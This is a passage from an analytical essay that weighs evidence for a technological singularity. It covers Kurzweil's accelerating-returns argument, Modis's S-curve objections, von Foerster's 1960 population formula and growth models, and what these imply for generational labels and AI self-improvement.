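Age would still matter, whatever happened to generational categories. A five-year-old would need someone to look after her, people of 30 would mostly be stronger than people of 85 unless medicine changed that, and people who had raised children would know things that others didn't. This doesn't weaken the argument, because generational labels are useful only if they predict something that age doesn't. But the labels could still look useful after they had stopped being useful, because researchers can't separate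 age effects from cohort effects with a single poll.

### Would access to AI predict more?

A researcher who can ask only a few questions wants the ones that predict most, so they may drop a generational label even if it still predicts something. For Mannheim's young peasants in remote parts of Prussia, year of birth mattered less than whether the upheavals of the time reached them. In a singularity, it might likewise matter less than whether people could use the most capable AI, had joined their minds to machines, or lived in a country that allowed either.

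Lifespans show how large such differences can be. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, the richest 1% of American women lived about 10 years longer than the poorest 1%, and the gap for men was almost 15 years. When life expectancy was rising by three years a decade, it took nearly fifty years to gain that much, so for men at the two ends of the income scale, money made about as much difference as being born half a century later. Part of the gap probably exists because illness makes people poor. Income would also predict less across the whole population, since few people are at either extreme.

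Whether access to AI would predict people's outlook better than birth year depends on whether those without it get it later or never. In the four-band model under steady change, if half the people in every birth year get new technology ten years after the rest, access explains about 7% of the variation in outlook and the generational label explains 87%. The delay would have to be about 36 years for access to predict as much as the label. If that half instead never gets the technology and grows up in the conditions that existed at the start, access explains 60% of the variation and the label 19%.

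Most past technologies reached some people late but eventually reached nearly everyone, which makes birth year more useful for grouping people. Vinge and Kurzweil, however, both allowed that some people would choose not to change, and others might be unable to afford the change or might live under a government that forbids it. If people who changed and people who didn't stayed separate for decades, we could infer little from a person's generation without knowing which group they belonged to. Access could also depend on age, in which case a generational label would keep some predictive power because it would partly indicate who had access.

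## Do past trends in technology point to a singularity?

A singularity would make generational labels useless only if change kept speeding up steeply. Kurzweil expects this mainly because of a claim about history that he calls the law of accelerating returns. He thinks technical progress has accelerated for as long as technology has existed, and that the same causes will keep accelerating it until it transforms human life.

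### The law of accelerating returns

The argument starts from feedback. Engineers use the best tools of one period to make the tools of the next, as when they design new computers using existing ones. Success also attracts money, which pays for more research and speeds up progress again. *The Singularity Is Near* gives the example of computing, which grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s into an industry with revenues of more than a trillion dollars.

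Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can improve exponentially forever. Each one follows an S-curve, and when it nears its limit, engineers switch to a different approach that has its own S-curve. By 2001 computing had made four such switches, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over. In his view, the switches keep overall growth exponential even though each technology levels off.

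He also offers a small mathematical model, in which *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that the yearly gain in *W* is proportional to *V*. Then d*W*/d*t* = *kW* for some constant *k*, so *W* grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, *k* keeps rising instead of staying constant, and the doubling times shrink.

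This result depends on the assumption that twice as much knowledge brings twice the yearly gain. If discoveries instead get harder to make, so that the yearly gain grows only with the square root of *W*, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. Exponential growth in spending would make knowledge grow exponentially again, but only while spending kept growing that way. The model describes how progress could accelerate, but showing that it has accelerated requires data.

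### A century of faster computers

Kurzweil's better evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The curve he fitted to the data rises from a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 to about 2.5 billion in 2000.

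Anyone can check the speed and price of a computer. Growth also continued through four changes of technology, so it can't have been a quirk of one kind of machine. But those changes don't guarantee that engineers will have another technology ready in time, and the chart covers only computers.

### Exponential or S-curve?

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that improvement in a particular area of technology usually speeds up at first and then levels off, according to *Technological singularity*. Kurzweil agrees about particular technologies, but his critic Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks the whole series of technologies levels off too. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that successive small S-curves add up to a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries,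 and Italy built its railways in three waves, before each series ended.

Early data can't settle whether a series has a ceiling or where it is. Here are four quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,014 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 24,681 | 7,662 |
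| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 91,294 | 9,906 |

The values with a ceiling *M* are 2^*t*/(1 + 2^*t*/*M*). By year 10 each quantity has grown roughly a thousandfold, and even the lowest ceiling has reduced it by only 9%. That difference would be hard to see on a chart that spans many powers of ten. Someone with ten years of data couldn't tell whether the quantity was about to grow another tenfold or another thousandfold.

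Modis's own work on world population shows how much an S-curve's ceiling can depend on the period it is fitted to. His curve for the twentieth century levels off at around 9 billion people, while his curve for the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

Modis nevertheless tries to work out how much growth is left. When a process has reached a share *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by *p*/(1 − *p*). That comes to 15% when *p* is 13%, a gap Modis thinks is obvious. He also says that trends seem to have a serious effect on society once they reach about 7 to 13% of their ceiling, so a trend that already matters can grow at most about fourteenfold. The arithmetic is right, but the claim about society generalises from three cases: American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, for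 which the ceiling was itself a forecast.

The point at which growth will level off can be as hard to predict as explosive growth. Modis wrote in 2012 that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and that outside the United States and the European Union it would stop at 33% until a new phase of growth began. The share of people online is now far larger in both the United States and the countries outside these two regions.

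Kurzweil responds to the ceiling argument by saying that the limit is very far away. Rabbits in a new habitat stop multiplying when food runs short, but he thinks technological advances help produce further advances, and that the physical limits on computing won't matter until after this century. This shows at most that physics leaves room for growth, since research could still slow down long before reaching those limits, for lack of money or ideas.

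Technological growth may also pause at times. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, points out that growth is slow between one S-curve and the next. Kurzweil's charts of computer memory and communications show such pauses, though he emphasises the recoveries.

Kurzweil argues that shorter intervals between new technologies show that progress is accelerating, but Modis calculates that product lifetimes also shrink as a technology runs out of possibilities. He imagines a worker loading boxes at a computer factory who notices that the names on them change three times as often as before. The worker could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Telling acceleration from exhaustion also requires knowing whether each new product is as big an improvement as the last.

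Extending a trend backwards can also give wrong results. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) estimated that the complexity of genomes has doubled about every 376 million years. They extended this trend back to a single unit of genetic code and concluded that life began 9.7 billion years ago, more than five billion years before the Earth formed. They accept this date and argue that life came from space. A simpler explanation is that complexity grew faster at the start, in which case the trend fits the data well but doesn't hold outside their range.

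### Who chose the milestones?

Kurzweil's other evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only 14 years between the personal computer and the Web. Both scales are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The points lie close to a straight line.

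People who list important events may include too many recent ones, which would make change seem to accelerate. Kurzweil argued that his line doesn't depend on his own choice of events, because he found the same acceleration when he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Modis, who collected those lists, is less confident in them. He says only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Another was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates, and most of the others came from specialists who concentrated on their own subjects.

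Even fifteen independent lists would share a bias, because all their authors lived at about the same time. Suppose that equally important events have always happened at a steady rate, and that the chance of an event making a list is inversely proportional to its age. List-makers would then name as many events from 100 to 200 years ago as from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago. The milestones would fall along a straight line on Kurzweil's chart even though the rate of events had stayed constant.

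Modis himself thinks fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern. When someone told him that he should have counted Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet", he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. Fading memory probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since few people would claim that technology changed as much between 1000 and 1200 as between 1800 and 2000. But we can't tell from the chart how much of the acceleration is real, so it is poor evidence for any particular curve.

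### Did the next milestones arrive on time?

Modis fitted two curves to 28 clusters of milestones and used the curves to predict when the next ones would occur. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, which makes the change each one brings inversely proportional to the time until the next.

| Next milestones after the internet | If change keeps accelerating | If change follows an S-curve |
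|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The accelerating version grows exponentially with the number of milestones, but hyperbolically in calendar time. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* makes the same point about Kurzweil's series. The curve implied that a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and that change would become infinite less than a year later. Nothing like that happened, so this curve was wrong, though Modis admitted that its date could easily be off by more than twenty years.

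About two decades after his original forecast, Modis judged in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three milestones the accelerating curve predicted by 2018 had occurred, and he took this as support for the S-curve. But in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone of 2023, fourteen years later than the accelerating curve predicted and ten years earlier than the S-curve did. He now uses a shorter list of fourteen milestones in human history, expects the next one around 2050, and thinks the pace of change is near its peak.

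His newer data hardly show a peak. The last three gaps between milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest of all. The result also depends heavily on which events count as milestones. Adding the smartphone (2007) would split the 28-year gap between the internet and AI into gaps of 12 and 16 years, and change would look faster still.

If Modis is right, the effect on generations would be the opposite of a singularity's. He thinks the baby boomers, whom he defines as people born between 1934 and 1972, will have seen more change than anyone before or after them. On his older S-curve, the gaps between milestones would lengthen to 45, 68 and then 124 years. Successive cohorts would grow up in increasingly similar worlds, and generational labels might stop being useful because too little was changing, as in Mannheim's peasant communities.

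### Why the singularity always looks near

Kevin Kelly makes a more basic objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, written about twenty years ago. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve seems to shoot upward near its latest point, wherever that point is. Kurzweil's milestone chart has the same problem because it measures time backwards from the present. Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

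We can test this with Modis's dates. From the invention of writing onwards, the time from each milestone to the next is between 41% and 90% of the earlier milestone's age in 2000. If we leave out the milestones after 1800 and measure ages as of that year, the range is 45% to 93%. Franklin's chart would have had fewer milestones, but they would have pointed just as clearly to his own time.

Forecasters made such predictions long before computers. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal production was doubling to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025), a date that has now passed.

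In Kurzweil's Arpanet example, the same doubling mattered more once the network was big. This is a fair defence of the idea that something important could happen at a particular time, but the date then has to come from knowledge of what machines can do and how people use them.

Kelly also thinks that people can't notice such a transition while they are in it. Nobody 100,000 years ago would have noticed that people had started to talk. He expects life to seem ordinary throughout the next hundred years even if the rules are changing. His view is plausible for a change as slow as the origin of language, but much less so for one that transforms working life in a decade.

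### Does growing complexity slow progress down?

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity wasn't near. They pointed out that trends like Kurzweil's are not laws of physics and can stop. They also argued that faster computers wouldn't be enough, because human-level AI would need software based on a deep understanding of human thought. The more scientists learn about the brain, the more detail they find, and the more specialised their knowledge has to become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

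Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they had underestimated how predictable technology is as a whole. He compared it to a gas, which follows reliable laws even though no one can predict the path of a single molecule. He also thought they had exaggerated the brain's complexity. The human genome holds only about 50 million bytes of information when compressed, so he argued that the brain's design must repeat the same patterns many times.

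The comparison with a gas is weak because a gas contains an enormous number of similar molecules, whereas computing has had only a handful of major changes in technology. The genome argument is better, but the genome's size only limits how long the brain's recipe can be, and a short recipe can produce something that takes a very long time to understand.

Kurzweil has often accused experts of "scientist's pessimism", and his favourite example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could read the rest within fifteen years, but the project finished slightly early. Experts can clearly underestimate an exponential trend badly. But reading the genome meant repeating one kind of measurement ever more cheaply, while Allen and Greaves were concerned with understanding what scientists had measured.

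Today's AI came mostly from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data. Developers didn't need the theory of human thought that Allen and Greaves considered necessary, and they didn't copy the brain in detail, the route Kurzweil had called most compelling. So the complexity brake didn't stop AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected. Research could still become harder as it advances, which matters for whether AI can speed up its own development.

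### How have Kurzweil's dated forecasts turned out?

Kurzweil has given dates for many of his predictions, which makes them easier to check than his law of accelerating returns. The predictions selected here are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to calculate his success rate.

| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and contact lenses write images onto the retina, and computers disappear from view | 2009 | Most people still look at screens |
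| Drugs let people eat as much as they like without gaining weight | About 2010–2015 | Effective weight-loss drugs came later and mainly reduce appetite |
| Computers read and understand text on their own | 2010s | Largely true by the early 2020s |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain | About 2023 | Apparently about 100 times too optimistic |
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | No such machine exists |
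| Computers pass for human in the Turing test, a typed conversation | End of the 2020s | Plausible, and possible already in short conversations |
| AI can do everything that any person can | 2029 | Not yet true |

Kurzweil made the forecast for 2009 in *Accelerating Intelligence*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly given 2029 as the date for an AI that can do everything a person can. The other forecasts are from his 2001 essay and 2005 book.

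Kurzweil's predictions have been most accurate about machine intelligence and least accurate about bodies and materials, as with the drug forecast. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted such drugs within fifty years, and Kurzweil objected that they would take only five to ten. He was treating biology as though it improved as fast as computers.

The shortfall in computing power comes from a newsletter, Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, which says that even Kurzweil's own data fell two orders of magnitude below his forecast. If this was the position in 2023, computing power per dollar had doubled about every eighteen months since 2000, when his formula required a doubling about every year. Growth was still roughly exponential, but the doubling time had stopped shrinking. (The comparison may be unfair to him. His forecast counted simple calculations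 for neural networks, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, so a different way of counting could explain the whole gap.)

The same figure also counts against Modis, who thought no trend could grow more than about fourteenfold from the "knee" of its curve. Kurzweil said in 2005 that such trends were reaching the knee, and the figure implies growth of roughly two-thousandfold since then.

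Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks far more reasonable now than when he first made it. In November 2026, Russell estimated that human-level AI was one to four years away, which would put it between 2027 and 2030. But LeCun's examples of driving and everyday physical skill are still obstacles to an AI that can do everything a person can. A system could outperform every mathematician and still be unable to clean a kitchen. If the 2029 date proves right, it will show that Kurzweil judged the progress of AI well, but it won't confirm the singularity he predicts for 2045, by which time he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

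### From computers to society

Trends in computing are a poor guide to the pace of change elsewhere, by Kurzweil's own figures. He estimates that computing power doubles every year and the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so computers become about a thousand times more powerful in the time it takes the overall rate to double. His forecast of 20,000 years of progress in this century relies on the slower rate, and the main evidence for that rate is the milestones.

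Other technologies have followed different curves. A comment in a forum discussion, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, notes that the top speed of aircraft and spacecraft rose exponentially until people reached space, then stopped rising, while DNA sequencing suddenly began to improve several times faster. Modis points out that demand matters too, since drivers no longer want ever faster cars. Engineers may therefore be able to improve a technology further without changing anyone's life.

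Kurzweil's best reply is that computing is a special case, because intelligence is useful for improving everything else. This could be true of AI in a way it wasn't of coal or aircraft. But past trends in the price of computing don't establish it, because it is a claim about what intelligent machines can do. Fisher and Severini report that Nick Bostrom, who takes the possibility of superintelligence very seriously, thinks it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. He considers both likely but neither guaranteed.

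Kurzweil's curve shows the computing power that $1,000 buys rising about 250-trillionfold during the twentieth century. Family life also changed a great deal, but nobody could have used the price of computing to work out how much or in what direction.

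## Does the long-run growth of population and output point to a singularity?

For centuries, world population and economic output both grew faster and faster. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a curve in the journal *Science* that closely matched past population and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. But the curve stayed accurate for so long after 1960 that the reason it later failed matters, especially as some writers think AI could restart the process behind it.

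### A population formula with an end date

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a simple hyperbola. From 1960, the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17.

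The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that its margin of error was five and a half years either way. Naming 13 November was probably a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, even when answering his critics.

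| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | about 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | almost 8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). But the actual population stayed ahead of the formula's prediction until about 1993. The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that he found the formula did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s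 and 1970s.

Yet population growth had already stopped accelerating. It peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, when the formula implied just over 1.5%. The real population therefore pulled ahead, and the formula's rising growth rate took thirty years to close the gap. During those years, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was doing well. As the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen put it in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right."

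The formula could never have held to the end. The Week points out that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby, but by the spring of 2025 the formula required it to.

### More people, more ideas

Fruit flies in a jar stop multiplying when they run short of room and food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population could better overcome the hazards of nature, and so grow faster.

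In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave this idea a clearer economic form, with two assumptions. The first is that each person has a small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. Twice as many people will then improve technology twice as fast. The second comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought population grows until the land can feed no more people. Better technology then increases the population rather than income per person.

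Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. If *P* is the population and *c* is a constant, then d*P*/d*t* = *cP*². The solution is a hyperbola, *P* = 1/(*c*(*T* − *t*)), which becomes infinite in year *T*. On von Foerster's curve, a population of one billion grows by about 0.5% a year, two billion by 1% and four billion by 2%.

Kremer also looked for evidence that didn't depend on the shape of a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe). If larger populations invent more, technology should have advanced fastest in the largest of these regions. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.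 This fits the theory well, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

A different mechanism can produce the same curve. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) treat growth as a process of combining things that already exist. For population, they count possible pairs of people, which increase with the square of the population and so also give a hyperbola. This is unconvincing as an account of reproduction, because twice as many people form about twice as many couples, not four times as many. A good fit to a hyperbola is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation.

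### Why the loop broke

Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, told Popular Science that the forecast rested on a misunderstanding of why population was growing. Better food, sanitation and medicine were keeping more children alive, and families weren't having many more children than before.

Falling child mortality can speed up population growth only for a while. Suppose women have six children each. If four die young, two survive to replace their parents and the population stays the same. If two die, the population doubles with each family generation, and if none die, it triples. Once all the children survive, the population can grow faster only if parents have more of them, but as people became richer, they had fewer.

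Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, makes the same point in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He adds that in surveys almost everywhere, people say they want about two children. Wider education for women, contraception and the move to cities also brought birth rates down. The United Nations now expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly, according to IBTimes UK.

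Spears thinks there was never any reason to expect population growth to keep accelerating. Ediev is more sympathetic to the idea, and says the curve may reflect a real feedback in which more people produced more knowledge and knowledge helped more people survive. They can both be right, because the feedback may have been real for centuries but depended on preventing deaths, and the preventable deaths were bound to run out.

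Only one half of Kremer's loop clearly broke. People kept having ideas that raised output, but the extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. The number of potential inventors therefore stopped growing in step with what technology could support. If output had kept following a hyperbola, economic growth would have been much faster. On the curve that Bellina and colleagues use for output, the yearly growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. They mention an earlier fit to economic data that put the singularity in 2005. On their curve, that date would have required growth of about 10% in 1985 and 20% in 1995, but the world economy grew by only about 3 or 4% in those years.

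### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

Growth can accelerate over history without following a hyperbola. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three modes of steady exponential growth. In his estimate, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. A fully industrial economy would double every 6.3 years. (The actual world economy has grown more slowly, which Hanson explains by treating it as still a mixture of farming and industry.)

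In Hanson's scheme, output grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another speed-up of similar size came, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that this might happen within a century. The evidence is weak because there have been only two earlier transitions. If he is right, and if everyday life changed along with output, it would change far too fast for sixteen-year generational labels.

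In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single model, which allowed for random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The model could have produced steady growth, but when fitted to the data it produced accelerating growth, with a median date of 2047 for infinite output. The shocks spread the possible dates over decades.

Roodman took the 2047 result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than steady-growth models suggest, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that economic activity could use up, the model could collapse as well as explode. Recent growth also doesn't fit an approaching explosion very well. On Bellina and colleagues' curve for output, a singularity in 2047 would require growth of nearly 10% in 2026, about three times the actual rate.

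Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, criticised this kind of reasoning in an essay the same year. He argued that figures for the distant past are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration, and that a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and later industry, could explain the record about as well. The output data are particularly weak. Nobody measured world output in the year 1000, so economists usually multiply a population estimate by an assumed income close to subsistence. The resulting series adds little evidence beyond the population estimates.

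The population estimates are uncertain too. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people in the year 1, while modern estimates mostly lie between 170 and 300 million. If the modern estimates are right, population grew more slowly over the following centuries than the formula implies, and most of the acceleration came later. Using data that start in 10,000 BCE, the physicist Victor Yakovenko found in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years, and entered a hyperbolic phase only around 1700. Ediev also finds that the formula fits extremely well from 1600 until about the middle of the twentieth century. A hyperbola therefore seems to describe three or four centuries of population growth better than the full two thousand years.

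The economist Wim Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of a new growth spiral to around 1700. But his date comes from a model that assumes six difficult steps in the development of life and civilisation, so it adds little support for anyone who doubts those steps.

This evidence helps Garfinkel's case, though it doesn't fit a sudden jump perfectly, because Yakovenko found that growth had already begun to accelerate gradually before 1700. The difference matters because the feedback behind a smooth curve could carry growth all the way to a singularity. If growth has instead sped up in a few jumps, another jump would need its own cause, and we could infer very little from the earlier ones about when it would come.

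### Why are there so many dates?

Writers have derived singularity dates from several kinds of evidence. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the philosopher Francis Heylighen extrapolates the feedback between social and technological progress to a date of around 2040. Bellina and colleagues use two lists of major events in the history of the universe, life and civilisation, one of which comes from Kurzweil and Modis.

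| Record behind the curve | Year of infinity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output, in an earlier study | 2005 | Bellina and colleagues |
| World population up to 1958 | 2026 | von Foerster |
| Major transitions in life and civilisation | 2027 | Bellina and colleagues |
| Milestones from Kurzweil and Modis | 2029 | Bellina and colleagues |
| World population in its hyperbolic phase | 2030 | Yakovenko |
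| Social and technological innovation | about 2040 | Heylighen |
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 | Roodman |

Apart from the first, these dates are close together, but they aren't independent. The studies of population rely on overlapping estimates, the output series depends on population, and the two lists of milestones share many events. The date also depends on the choice of formula. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a formula with a different exponent fits population reasonably well and puts the singularity around 2100.

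For a simple hyperbola, the number of years until the singularity is 1 divided by the current growth rate. Growth of 1.5% a year would imply an infinite population in about 67 years, which is about how far ahead von Foerster's date was in 1960. World population now grows by about 0.85% a year, so the same rule would put the singularity about 118 years away. When growth slows, the predicted date moves later, and a forecaster can always explain a missed date by fitting the curve again.

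In their 1960 article, von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the 2026 date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Bellina and colleagues misread this as meaning that Charlemagne, with the data of his time, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one only 30 years ahead. On the original claim, Napoleon's forecast would have fallen between about 1997 and 2057, so he would not have expected a singularity in his own near future.

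According to Birchenall, someone in 200 BCE who projected forward the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000. He describes the mistake as treating the conditions of one period as a law of history. Von Foerster's formula also fails when extended into the past, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

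Bellina and colleagues also make a more technical objection. Infinity appears only when the mathematics treats growth as continuous. If the population grows in separate steps, it is finite after every step. They are right, but the stepwise population still becomes impossibly large within a few years of the date when the continuous model reaches infinity. In a yearly version of the hyperbola, *P*²/179 billion people are added each year. Starting from 179 billion people, there are 358 billion after one year and about 2 × 10^24 after six, or several billion people for every square metre of the Earth.

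### Could AI restart the loop?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity and that AI might bring it back. Industrial machines raised each worker's output but didn't produce new ideas, so even a richer world needed more people to get many more researchers. If AI systems can do research, a company can turn money into researchers by buying computers. In the SSC Podcast version (2019), Alexander calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

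Money would then pay for AI systems that do research, their ideas would raise output, and the higher output would provide more money. This loop could run much faster than the old one, because a human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, while a developer can copy a trained AI system as soon as there is a computer to run it on.

For this to restore hyperbolic growth, AI would have to replace people in all the essential parts of research. If people still had to choose the problems or check the results, the number of people would still limit progress. Companies would also have to keep spending a large enough share of the extra output on more AI. As parents became richer, they could have paid for more children, but they preferred to spend the money in other ways. The owners of AI have a stronger financial reason to multiply it, at least while each new system earns more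 than it costs. Hyperbolic growth would also require enough chips and electricity, and the rest of the economy would have to use the new ideas.

The argument also relies on Kremer's assumption that twice as many researchers make technology improve twice as fast. American patents provide some evidence against this. Bellina and colleagues find that their number has grown roughly exponentially since the late nineteenth century, even though the country's population and wealth rose enormously. If the assumption held for patents, their growth rate should have risen with the number of inventors. Patents are a crude measure, since one may protect a new kind of engine and another a slightly better bottle cap, and American inventors also use ideas from other countries. Still, if discoveries get harder to make, a growing number of AI researchers might produce only steady growth.

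Tiroler Tageszeitung reports that Birchenall extends the warning to AI, where current progress may be real and have large consequences without leading to endlessly accelerating growth. This is a good reason not to predict a date from a growth curve, but it doesn't refute Alexander's argument, which is about a mechanism. The old loop broke because of a fact about people that need not apply to machines.

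Von Foerster wanted societies to adopt what he called a "peoplo-stat" to hold population at a chosen level, as a thermostat holds a temperature. Ediev remarks that people turned out to have one already, because they wanted only about two children. AI systems have no comparable limit of their own. Their numbers will stop growing only if they cost too much, a necessary resource runs short, or people decide to stop making more.

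## Can AI that improves AI produce the acceleration?

AI systems can do some of the research that produces better AI systems, so progress in AI could speed up even if no past trend pointed that way. This requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, which is not guaranteed. In 2026 AI systems were already doing part of the research at leading companies, so the dispute was largely about how strong this feedback was.

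### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good thought that because an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That doesn't follow, since the next machine might be only slightly better, and the one after that might take twice as long to design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that there may be no explosion if ideas get harder to find or if research runs short of something AI can't supply.

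The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in 2010. He called a machine with human-level intelligence AI, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person AI+, and a superintelligence AI++. Leaving aside disasters and deliberate attempts to stop the process, his argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
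3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

The second premise depends on whether someone can extend whatever method produced human-level AI. The third depends on whether more intelligent machines are also better at designing machines, by enough to keep the process going. The philosopher David Thorstad disputed this assumption of sustained growth in 2024, partly on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process.

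### Can a clever machine make itself cleverer?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but thought a runaway improbable. He thought one of his strongest objections was to Chalmers's second premise. Chalmers had written that if machine learning produced an AI, people would probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards. Walsh replied that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at learning tasks. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't improved deep learning itself, because people still had to design every better algorithm. He saw the same pattern in people, who find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better at learning in general.

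This was a good objection to the AI of 2016, since a program that recognises speech can't do research. It is weaker against systems that write software. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems in AI research, though the models still solve few complex debugging problems.

Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a special point beyond which progress takes off. He thought the argument for a singularity assumes its own conclusion when it says people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the acceleration. He is right that human level isn't special, but the argument needs only some level at which machines speed up AI research. Machines might reach that level while still being worse than a child at everyday tasks such as tidying a room.

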